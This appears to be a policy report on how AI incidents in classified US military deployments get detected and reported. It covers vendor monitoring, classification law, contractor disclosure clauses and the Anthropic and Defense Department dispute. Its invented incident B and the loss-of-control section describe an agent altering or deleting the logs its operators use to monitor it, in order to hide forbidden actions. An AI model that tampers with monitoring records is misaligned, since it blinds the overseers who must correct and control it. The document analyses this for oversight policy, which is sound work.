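# Reporting AI safety incidents that occur in classified deployments

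## What is a classified AI deployment, and what counts as an incident in one?

A classified deployment is the use of an AI model on a government system approved for classified information, whoever hosts the system. The US Department of Defense now runs commercial models this way, from the same families as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies that train such models are called frontier developers, a term that California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

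Outside classified work, these companies have a growing set of duties when a model fails. State and European laws require them to report certain events, they make further promises in their own safety frameworks (published policies on how they assess and manage severe risks), and several of them routinely disclose failures. If a model misleads an analyst on a secret network, the failure may be the kind a reporting law was written to catch, but secrecy law may make it a crime to describe that failure to the office that collects the reports. What happens to the duty to report then depends on how governments keep secrets, who runs the machines, and what kind of failure it was.

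### Levels, clearances and compartments

The US government sorts its national security secrets into three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defined them by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Information keeps its level when it is quoted elsewhere. An account of a model's error that quotes a Secret intelligence summary is therefore itself Secret, even if the error is trivial and the model makes it every day for civilian users.

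A person needs a clearance to read classified information. The government grants one if, after a background investigation, it finds that it can trust the person with secrets up to a given level. Company employees can hold clearances, and frontier developers that work with the military employ some people who do. A clearance alone does not give access, because under the need-to-know rule a person may see a particular secret only if official work requires it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a model for one military command has no right to browse another command's files, even those classified at the lower level of Secret.

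Compartments narrow access further. Each one covers particular sources, methods or programmes and has its own list of admitted people. Intelligence agencies use them for sensitive compartmented information, and the Department of Defense has special access programs that work similarly. Two people with identical clearances can share an office and be forbidden to discuss their work with each other. For incident reporting, need to know and compartments may well matter more than the three classification levels, because a developer can hire cleared staff but cannot decide what those staff need to know.

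### The networks and the companies on them

The department grades its cloud computing systems by "Impact Level", according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified information. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that more than 1.3 million department personnel had used by May 2026, runs at that level, according to *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) in DefenseScoop, a trade publication on military technology. A failure there therefore falls outside the definition of a classified deployment. Impact Level 6 handles information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Level 7 also stops at Secret, but DefenseScoop describes it as the grade for Top Secret and other highly sensitive material.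 DefenseScoop's version is more plausible, because the department would have little use for a stricter grade with the same upper limit.

In May 2026 the War Department, a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, announced agreements with eight companies to bring AI onto networks of both grades "for lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok. Reflection is a start-up that builds models with openly available weights.) Some early press accounts leave out Oracle, but Oracle (2026) published its own notice of an agreement on 1 May. The department's short announcement contains nothing about what anyone would do after a failure, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorised to operate on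 classified networks.

The phrase "lawful operational use" follows a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Anthropic's Claude had reached classified networks earlier as part of the toolkit of Maven. Palantir builds Maven, which is the military's main system for combining intelligence data and proposing targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes", the talks collapsed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users already had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

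As the Maven case illustrates, the company that trains a model is often not the one that hosts it. Three arrangements are possible:

- An integrator, such as Palantir, builds the model into a larger product and deals with the military user.
- A cloud provider runs the model in a data centre approved for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, in which OpenAI keeps control of its own safety software.
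- The agency runs the model on its own machines. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can copy and operate without the developer's help.

The public record does not show which arrangement applies to each of the eight companies. The military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, as Toh and Ayoub (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, note in *The Business of Military AI*. The known cases suggest that an integrator or a cloud provider usually hosts proprietary models. Michael has said that the department also sought open-source suppliers, so agencies may host models themselves more often in the future.

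### Four kinds of incident

"Incident" covers events with very different causes, and it helps to separate four of them.

The most familiar kind of incident is a malfunction, in which the model does its assigned task badly without anyone intending it to. For example, it might invent a source, misread an image, or drop the caveat that made a sentence true. The harm usually happens because a person trusted the output and acted on it, so investigators can argue about how much of the blame belongs to the software.

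Misuse by an authorised user occurs when someone with a valid account and the right clearance uses the model for a purpose that the law or the contract forbids. The model may work perfectly, in which case performance statistics will not reveal the misuse. Finding it requires someone to look at what users ask for, which on a classified network means looking at classified work.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its operators set, or undermines their ability to monitor or stop it. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions in software with little supervision. Loss of control can look identical to a malfunction until somebody reconstructs the sequence of events. For example, an agent might delete a log file in a mistaken attempt to free up disk space, or it might delete the file because it recorded a forbidden action, which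 is much more alarming.

Theft of model weights is a security breach. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without its safeguards. If the military uses a model, thieves could take its weights from the developer's offices without touching a classified network, and much of the evidence would then be unclassified.

A Senate bill from October 2026 suggests which events legislators worry about. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), large AI contractors would have to tell the Department of Defense about unauthorised access, exfiltration, sabotage, evaded safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions". Most of these involve theft or loss of control. Vincent does not list misuse by the department's own personnel, perhaps because the bill is about the security of contractors.

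Any of the four can also be a near miss, an event that caused no harm but could have in foreseeable circumstances. Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of near misses. Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet about, because they leave no victims to ask questions.

### What governments have confirmed

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly confirmed an AI incident in a classified deployment. This is weak evidence about how often such incidents happen, because the public record would look much the same if they were common but secret as it would if they were rare.

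The press has reported several possible incidents. The most serious is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which a UN fact-finding mission attributed to two US cruise missiles and which killed 157 people, including 123 children, by the mission's count. AI's role in the strike is much less well documented than the strike itself. Bloomberg, citing people involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that military records still labelled the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays these claims and adds that Bloomberg did not describe the software as ordering or carrying out the attack. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly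 Iran school strike* also relies on unnamed sources for the conclusion in its title.

Both accounts are consistent with a human failure to keep the records current, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give the software that passed the error along. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data, according to Erfan's (2026) newsletter post *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, whose headline goes well beyond its evidence. The post also quotes the Pentagon as saying that the matter remains under investigation.

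Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven in the war, but not whether it failed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its functions at a Palantir conference in March, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Minab investigation in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. As of late October, the department had not published them or announced a date for doing so. EconoTimes' account also does not establish whether a language model contributed to the recommendation or only Maven's other software did.

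A second reported incident was a near miss. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that an intelligence report produced with the help of AI falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the spring of 2026. The military nearly intercepted and boarded the ship, according to Schuler's (2026) summary of the CNN story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. If the account is right, this was a malfunction of the most worrying sort, and it was caught late. However, the account relies on unnamed sources and has no known official confirmation.

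The third case may not belong here, because it is unclear whether the network involved was classified. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by the magazine WIRED that an agent operated inside a Pentagon network for two months and appears to have sent login details to a risky website.

### An invented example

None of these cases is firm enough to test a statute against, so the following sections use an invented case that does not describe any real event, company or unit.

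A frontier developer's model runs on a Secret network of the Department of Defense. Three incidents occur there:

- Incident A: the model fabricates a detail in an intelligence summary. The detail contributes to a decision to strike a site, and the strike kills civilians.
- Incident B: an agent built on the model alters the logs that its operators use to monitor it. No one is harmed.
- Incident C: an authorised user employs the model for surveillance that the developer's contract with the department forbids.

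A is a malfunction with a human decision between the error and the deaths. B is a loss of control and also a near miss. C is misuse, and the model may have performed as designed. The example leaves out theft of weights. It also doesn't specify whether the agency, a cloud provider or an integrator hosts the model, because the host affects who could find out about an incident.

### Who might receive a report

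The agency that uses the model is the obvious first recipient of a report because it holds the clearances, knows the operation, and can withdraw the tool the same day. But it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing report, and in incident C one of its own people is responsible.

Congress can receive classified reports through its committees, and it controls the department's money, but it depends on someone in the executive branch to tell it that there is something to ask about. Lawmakers learned of Minab because the destruction of a school is visible from outside, whereas Incident B would leave nothing for outsiders to see.

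A civilian regulator is in a harder position. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, collects reports of "critical safety incidents", which state law requires frontier developers to report. Its officials ordinarily have no need to know about a military operation, even if some of them may hold clearances. The public can receive at most an unclassified version, written so that people without clearances may read it. For A, even saying that an AI error contributed to a strike might disclose how the military chooses targets.

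The developer has a different kind of claim because it is usually the only party that can retrain the model, and it may be selling a close relative of that model to millions of civilian customers. If the agent in incident B altered its logs because of something it learned in training, the civilian model could have the same tendency. The department doesn't have the training data and has little reason to look for the problem in the civilian model.

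## Would the developer know that an incident had happened?

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. California's reporting law, for example, gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the company never discovers the incident, the 15 days never start, and it can leave the incident unreported without breaking the rule.

In an ordinary commercial deployment, customers' requests pass through the developer's safeguards, and after a complaint its staff can often check the logs of what users asked and what the model did. On a classified network, someone else may run the safeguards and keep the logs. How much the developer can see depends on who runs the model and who runs the monitoring software.

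### A cloud that the developer monitors

OpenAI has described an arrangement with the Department of Defense that is fairly favourable to discovering incidents. It reached the agreement on 27 February 2026, published an account the next day, and announced additional contract language on 2 March. The terms allow deployment only in the cloud, which rules out "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the software that surrounds a model and checks how people use it. The stack includes classifiers, programs that recognise particular kinds of request or answer. OpenAI runs and updates these classifiers, and expects them to let it check independently whether the department has crossed any of its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

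The power to update classifiers is valuable because each one detects only what it was built to detect. If a new kind of failure appeared among civilian users, OpenAI could in principle build a classifier for it and run it on the classified system too.

Under the arrangement, cleared OpenAI engineers also help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". That could mean a researcher reads suspicious conversations every day or attends a meeting every few months.

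The published text does not require the department to tell OpenAI when a model fails, or specify whom OpenAI should tell if its own staff notice first. It also does not specify who reads the classifiers' alerts, whether alerts or logs may leave the classified cloud, or how long anyone keeps them. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant language, so the rest of the contract may include a notification clause. The department plans a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, which might become a place to discuss failures, but OpenAI describes it as a forum on capabilities, privacy and national security challenges. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach.

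### A model that another company hosts

Anthropic saw much less, and its lawsuits have made unusual detail about this public. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform approved for data up to Secret, and calls Claude the first large language model known to operate inside classified systems. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that the model was in Amazon's Top Secret cloud and that military users reached it through Palantir's software. By this account, both Amazon and Palantir stood between Anthropic and those users.

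In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

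Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that after deployment the company cannot use "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (Probes are tools that read a model's internal activity.) Anthropic had a strong motive to stress this, because it was arguing that it could not interfere with military operations. But the government had an equally strong motive to prove the opposite, and it failed to do so in Lin's court. Lin noted that the government had backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. Anthropic's claim that it cannot monitor these deployments is therefore fairly well supported.

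The developer would learn of a failure mostly from the customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. A refusal is about the easiest fault to learn of, because it obstructs the user immediately and nobody has to admit a mistake to report it. A convincing falsehood is harder to learn of, because it gives the user no reason to complain until it is too late.

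Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage terms, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Claude may have performed very well, but the company would have heard much the same if analysts had corrected the errors they caught without reporting them.

Anthropic regularly learns about faults through one channel, the testing done before a new Claude model enters operational use. Cloud providers and the department run these tests without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback, but it hears only what the department chooses to pass on. It also cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. An unreported fault therefore stays on the classified network until the next version arrives, and that version may well have it too.

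### Weights on an isolated network

A developer sees least when the agency installs the weights on its own machines with no outside connection, because no prompts, logs or alerts reach the developer. If the weights are openly available, the developer may not know that the military uses the model. OpenAI's cloud-only terms rule out such an installation, but it would be natural for an open-weight developer such as Reflection.

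It is harder to tell whether Google and xAI would know. Vincent reported that their May agreements allow "lawful operational use", which limits what the department may do with a model but does not settle who may read the logs. OpenAI accepted a similar phrase, "all lawful purposes", and kept its own classifiers, but another developer could accept such a phrase, hand over the model and see nothing of how it is used.

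OpenAI has accused other AI companies, without naming them, of reducing their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The charge partly fits Anthropic's government work. Lin described the policy that applied to the department as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The policy was not Anthropic's only safeguard, because it also trained Claude to behave in certain ways, but training does not help the developer find out what happened later. Anthropic was not much better placed to discover an incident than the supplier of an isolated model, and its main advantage was having a partner it could ask.

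### The question about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether Claude was used, and that the question had caused real concern at the Pentagon.

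The Wall Street Journal's sources said that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed the model, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. The administration official instead described a conversation between executives in which Anthropic's side implied that it might disapprove because the raid had involved gunfire. IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation* reports this version and Anthropic's reply that it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the department. In that reply, Anthropic did not say whether it had discussed the subject with Palantir.

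When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, he denied that the company had raised any such concerns with Palantir or brought up the subject beyond standard operating conversations, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

Judge Lin could not settle the matter from the government's record. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had made the case against Anthropic, attributed the question to an unnamed executive. Nothing showed whether that executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, worried that the operation was illegal or immoral, or had some other reason for asking. But neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

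If somebody at Anthropic did ask, the most natural explanation is that the company didn't know the answer. A developer with access to the logs would have had less need to call Palantir. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael counted the question among his reasons for treating the company as a supply chain risk, complaining that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a permitted use during active military operations. Other developers may conclude that it is dangerous to ask an integrator what their model did, even when they only want to know whether it worked, which would be a serious problem if asking is their only way to find out.

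### Two rulings on influence

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes. On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", holding, among other things, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

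The appeals case centred on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority decided that manipulation needs no bad motive. They read "manipulate" as arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as simply decline to allow, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the court noted that these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The court also pointed to the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

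Anthropic replied that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The court therefore accepted that a developer's influence before deployment is a security risk, even if the developer has no access afterwards.

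Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the statute at subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Her warning bears directly on incident C, in which a developer would have to detect a forbidden use before it could enforce its contract. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court probably will.

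The majority's reasoning concerned a developer's power to change or restrict a model, not to read its logs. But the statute's definition of supply chain risk also mentions extracting data and surveilling a system. A government lawyer could argue that those words cover vendor monitoring, although it would be odd to apply them to monitoring that the department had agreed to.

### The case against vendor monitoring

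In the Anthropic dispute, the government objected mainly to Anthropic having control over how the government used its model. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses of its model. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

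The same objection could also be made against monitoring. A company that can watch an operation can protest about it, leak it, or threaten to withhold the next model. Sending copies of classified prompts to the developer would also give foreign spies another place to look for them. The department also raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals as a concern. Anthropic replied that many leading AI companies employ them.

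A vendor can monitor a model without being able to shut it off, which weakens the control part of this argument. Claude Gov's risk scoring, for example, cannot affect the model. Anthropic says it also proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. On the same day that Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, the department reached its agreement with OpenAI, which runs and updates its own classifiers. OpenAI thus obtained more technical power over a running system than Anthropic had. The department evidently tolerates vendor monitoring when it accepts the vendor's other terms.

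The worry about spies is harder to dismiss, but it is mainly a reason to keep the logs on the classified network and let cleared staff read them there. It is unclear whether OpenAI's version of this works. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the reported "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business he was losing. Still, OpenAI described its safeguards when it announced the deal, before they could have much of a track record on the new system, so its account shows what the company intended rather than what the classifiers catch.

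### What cleared staff can pass on

Cleared employees help the developer see an incident, but they may not be able to tell the people who could fix it. Suppose one of the developer's engineers working on the Secret network notices the altered logs of incident B. A copy of the logs would be classified, and so would a description that revealed what the agent was working on.

The people best able to find the cause are probably at the developer's headquarters, where they have the training data and the tools for experiments. Many of them have no clearance, and those who do may still lack the need to know. Even a cleared researcher who gets permission to see the evidence has to study it on one network and run the experiments on another, without carrying notes between the two networks.

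The engineer usually doesn't get to decide whether a sentence such as "the agent edited its own logs" reveals a secret, even if they might reasonably think it doesn't. A wrong guess could end a career or lead to prosecution, so the safe course is to say nothing until someone in the government approves the wording. The department also controls the engineer's access. Anthropic told the appeals court that any of its cleared engineers with access to a deployed model would get that access solely from the department and work under the department's oversight.

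One employee may know about an incident while the safety team and the lawyers who file reports do not. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a company doesn't know about an incident or isn't allowed to discuss it. For example, when reporters asked about the Maduro raid, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation, "classified or otherwise", according to Newser.

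### Incidents A, B and C

An arrangement like OpenAI's would probably not reveal to the developer the fabricated detail that contributed to the strike in incident A. Classifiers can look for a type of request, such as one for help with a weapon, but a false sentence in an intelligence summary looks like a true one. To recognise the error, somebody must compare the summary with the underlying intelligence, which the agency holds. Even the agency might miss the model's part in the strike unless its investigators traced the detail back through the summary to the model. An integrator that hosts the model could supply the relevant logs if asked. On an isolated network, the agency would have to reconstruct the incident by itself, and the developer might read about the strike in the newspapers without suspecting that its model was involved.

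Developer-run safeguards are much more useful in incident B. If the developer's software keeps a separate record that the agent cannot alter, the two sets of logs will not match, and a cleared safety researcher would understand why that is alarming. If the agent can reach the only copy, it may erase the evidence of its misbehaviour. An integrator could notice the missing entries, treat them as an ordinary software fault and repair the system without calling the developer, especially since nobody was harmed. On an isolated network, the agency's own administrators would have to make that judgement, and they may never have seen such behaviour.

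The developer might also discover the tendency behind B by catching a civilian model altering its logs, and could then warn the department. This could work in all three arrangements if the developer knows the department is a customer. It is an imperfect substitute because government versions can differ from commercial ones. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that its ordinary models might refuse. A change in training can change other behaviour too, so a clean record among civilian users would not show that the classified version was safe.

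OpenAI designed its classifiers to catch events like the forbidden surveillance in incident C, but they might catch it only in part. A request to map one person's contacts could be lawful foreign intelligence work or illegal domestic spying, depending on who the person is and what authority the analyst has. The analyst's purpose also matters, because the language OpenAI added in March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance. An alert would give the company grounds to ask the department for an explanation, but it would not prove a breach.

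With Claude Gov, the monitor might have given the same requests a high risk score, but Anthropic could not have read the score. The company would have depended on Palantir or the department to report misuse by the department's own personnel. On an isolated network there might be no score, and the developer would probably learn of the surveillance only from a whistle-blower, who would face the same secrecy rules as the engineer in incident B.

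## What do classification rules let a developer say, and to whom?

The engineer who notices the altered logs of incident B has two reasons to keep quiet. Some of what they saw is classified, and disclosing it could be a crime. Much of the unclassified information is covered by the developer's contract, and the company could lose its business with the department if they disclose it. A cautious lawyer would advise asking the government first in both cases. But different officials give permission for each kind of information, and some details of the incident may need no permission.

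### Who can make a fact secret

The basic classification rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). No later order appears to have replaced it, and the current security regulation for contractors still requires officials to classify information under it.

Only an original classification authority can decide in the first place that something is secret. The President, the Vice President and the agency heads whom the President designates have this power, and they can delegate it in writing to particular officials. No company employee has it. The official must also find that:

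- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
- the information belongs to at least one of eight categories;
- its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way that the official can identify or describe.

If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must leave the information unclassified.

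The eight categories are broad, covering military plans and operations, foreign government information, intelligence activities and methods, foreign relations, scientific and economic matters relating to national security, the protection of nuclear materials, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. The vulnerabilities category matters most for incident B, because an agent that can edit the logs its operators rely on is a weakness in a military system, even if it was only sorting maintenance requests at the time.

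Most people who mark documents as secret are doing derivative classification, which means carrying existing markings over to new material that repeats or reveals the same secrets, rather than making an original decision about what is secret. Company employees may do this if they have had training within the past two years. They work from marked documents or from a classification guide, which is a list by an original classification authority of a programme's secret facts. The engineer would be classifying derivatively if they quoted the agent's Secret instructions in a memo about incident B.

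The guide may have no entry for an agent that edits its logs, especially if officials wrote the guide before the agent was deployed. In that case, the order requires a contractor who produces information and believes it needs classification to protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The contractor must therefore keep the memo secret during that time, even though nobody with authority has classified it.

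Classification applies to information, not to the machine that holds it. Under the federal rules for contractors in the eCFR, for example, an email on a classified system is not a derivatively classified document if only its attachment is classified. By the same logic, a sentence about log editing doesn't become Secret just because the engineer typed it on a Secret network. But someone still has to review the sentence before it can leave that network, and the reviewer may know little about AI.

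The order also lets officials classify a combination of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals an association that the separate facts do not, and if that association meets the ordinary tests for secrecy. For example, the model's version, the date of the failure and the name of a military unit might each be unclassified, but together they might show that the unit was relying on a faulty agent in the week of an operation. This rule complicates incident reporting because incident forms collect such facts together.

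Classification eventually ends. If the official can't set an earlier date, the default is 10 years from the decision, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough, with longer periods for a few subjects such as human sources. By then, information about incident B would have more historical than engineering value.

### The ban on hiding mistakes

The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. The White House's *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information* (1982), whose correct number is 12356, contained this ban in almost the same words. The ban looks as if it should keep a good deal of information about all three invented incidents unclassified, especially incident C, where a government employee broke the rules.

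In practice it rarely does, mainly because it depends on the official's purpose. An official may classify the altered logs because they reveal a vulnerability, and may also be relieved that no journalist will read them. If the vulnerability is a good reason to classify the logs, that relief doesn't make the classification improper. To show a breach, a challenger would need evidence that the official's real aim was concealment, and the agency usually holds that evidence.

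Enforcement is also weak. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Judges review classification when somebody sues for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but they usually defer to the agency's sworn explanation of the harm that release would do. An official who classifies improperly can in theory face reprimand, suspension or removal, while a person who discloses a secret can also face prison, so anyone weighing those penalties will lean towards secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* recounts how Congress tried to correct this with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010. But the Act left classification decisions with the same agencies.

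A person with authorised access can challenge a classification internally, and is "encouraged and expected" to do so under the order. Under the eCFR, a contractor first asks the contracting agency to correct the problem and, if that fails, files a formal written challenge. If it has no written answer after 60 days, it can ask the agency that supervises its security for help. If it has no response after 120 days, it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its seats belong to the National Security Advisor, the intelligence director's office, the National Archives and three departments (Defense, Justice and State). An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President.

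The government may not punish a company for making a challenge, but the company has to keep protecting the information in the meantime. Because 120 days is eight times the 15 days that California allows for an incident report, a challenge is nearly useless for meeting a reporting deadline, though it could help to correct the public record a year later.

Two other provisions may help a developer more than the ban, and neither requires proof of bad faith. The agency that originates a classified document must mark which portions are classified and which are not. When classified information makes up a small part of a document, the writer must, whenever practicable, move it into a classified addendum or produce a version at the lowest possible classification level. An engineer who wants headquarters to know about the log editing would therefore do better to ask for one unclassified paragraph than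 to accuse the agency of a cover-up.

### What the company has agreed to

A company that handles classified information belongs to the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules are in Part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations. The program remains in force after this year's rewrite of defence procurement rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in July, provides that its sections on contractors' unclassified systems do not affect the program's requirements.

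Each classified contract comes with a security specification, normally on DD Form 254. The form identifies what is classified in that contract, and the company must follow it. Its public-release clause also covers unclassified information. The company may not publish information about the contract until the appropriate government office approves, unless Part 117 makes an exception. It sends its request to the office named in the specification, with the approximate release date and intended medium.

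The exceptions in Part 117 normally let a company disclose that it has won a contract, the contract's general purpose and type, its total value in most cases, and whether the work will require hiring or dismissing people. The company may also repeat information that officials have already approved for release. None of the exceptions covers a fault in the product. Declassification doesn't give permission either, so the company must still ask for approval before it publishes declassified material.

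A defence procurement clause can restrict even a confidential report to a regulator, which a company might argue falls outside these provisions because they concern disclosure to the public. *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016) bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract", or to a related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation, including a state regulator or another developer. It makes exceptions for releases the contracting officer has approved in writing beforehand, information already in the public domain, and certain research that the officer has determined to be fundamental. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the intended release, but the clause sets no deadline for the answer.

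It is harder to confirm that this clause is still in force in its old form. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists a replacement, dated 3 February 2026, for the part of the rules that prescribed it. But Govly's *Request for Public Comment on DFARS Information Collection Extension* (2026) summarises the department's May proposal to keep collecting contractors' requests for approval. The requirement therefore seems to still apply, though newer contracts may word it differently. Contracts signed earlier keep the old clause unless the parties change them.

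An AI agreement might also lack the clause. The department buys some new technology through "other transactions", flexible agreements that don't automatically include standard procurement clauses. The parties can still add the restriction themselves. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* copies the disclosure clause almost word for word, replacing "contract" with "agreement". The department has not published the full text of its May 2026 agreements with AI companies, so outsiders can't tell whether those agreements contain a similar clause.

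A developer that supplies the military through an integrator may face a further step, because the standard clause requires the main contractor to impose a similar restriction on its subcontractors, who must send their requests through it. A developer in Anthropic's former position might have had to ask Palantir to ask the department. Other agencies' rules can be less restrictive. A Commerce Department clause, *1352.209-72 Restrictions against disclosure* (2010), covers information that the contracting officer or the officer's representative has designated, whereas the defence clause covers everything about the contract unless an exception applies.

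A company that breaks only the contract clause risks termination of the contract, a bad performance record and perhaps exclusion from future work, but nobody goes to prison for it. None of these limits prevents a company from sending the government the security reports that contractors must file.

### What the employee has signed

Each cleared employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, normally Standard Form 312, before seeing anything classified. The agreement binds the employee personally and doesn't expire, so it still applies after they leave the company. An employee who is unsure whether information is classified must get confirmation from an authorised official before disclosing it to someone without access, so the engineer from incident B can't rely on their own judgement that "the agent edited its own logs" is harmless to disclose. The government can ask a court to block a disclosure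 that breaches the agreement and can claim any money the employee earned from it.

Employees with access to sensitive compartmented information sign a stricter agreement, which requires them to submit relevant writings, including research papers and blog posts, for pre-publication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it. The government did not argue in that case that the book contained classified information, so the promise to submit a text is binding even if the text contains no secrets. The author also cannot use the challenge procedure to escape a slow review, because the executive order excludes documents that a nondisclosure agreement requires the author to submit.

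Several criminal statutes reinforce these agreements. The most important is section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act of 1917. Under it, a person who wilfully passes national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. If the information isn't in a document or other object, the person must also have had reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 798 protects classified information about codes and intercepted communications, which could matter in incident A if the summary drew on intercepts. Section 1924 punishes contractors and officials who knowingly remove classified documents without authority, intending to keep them in an unauthorised place.

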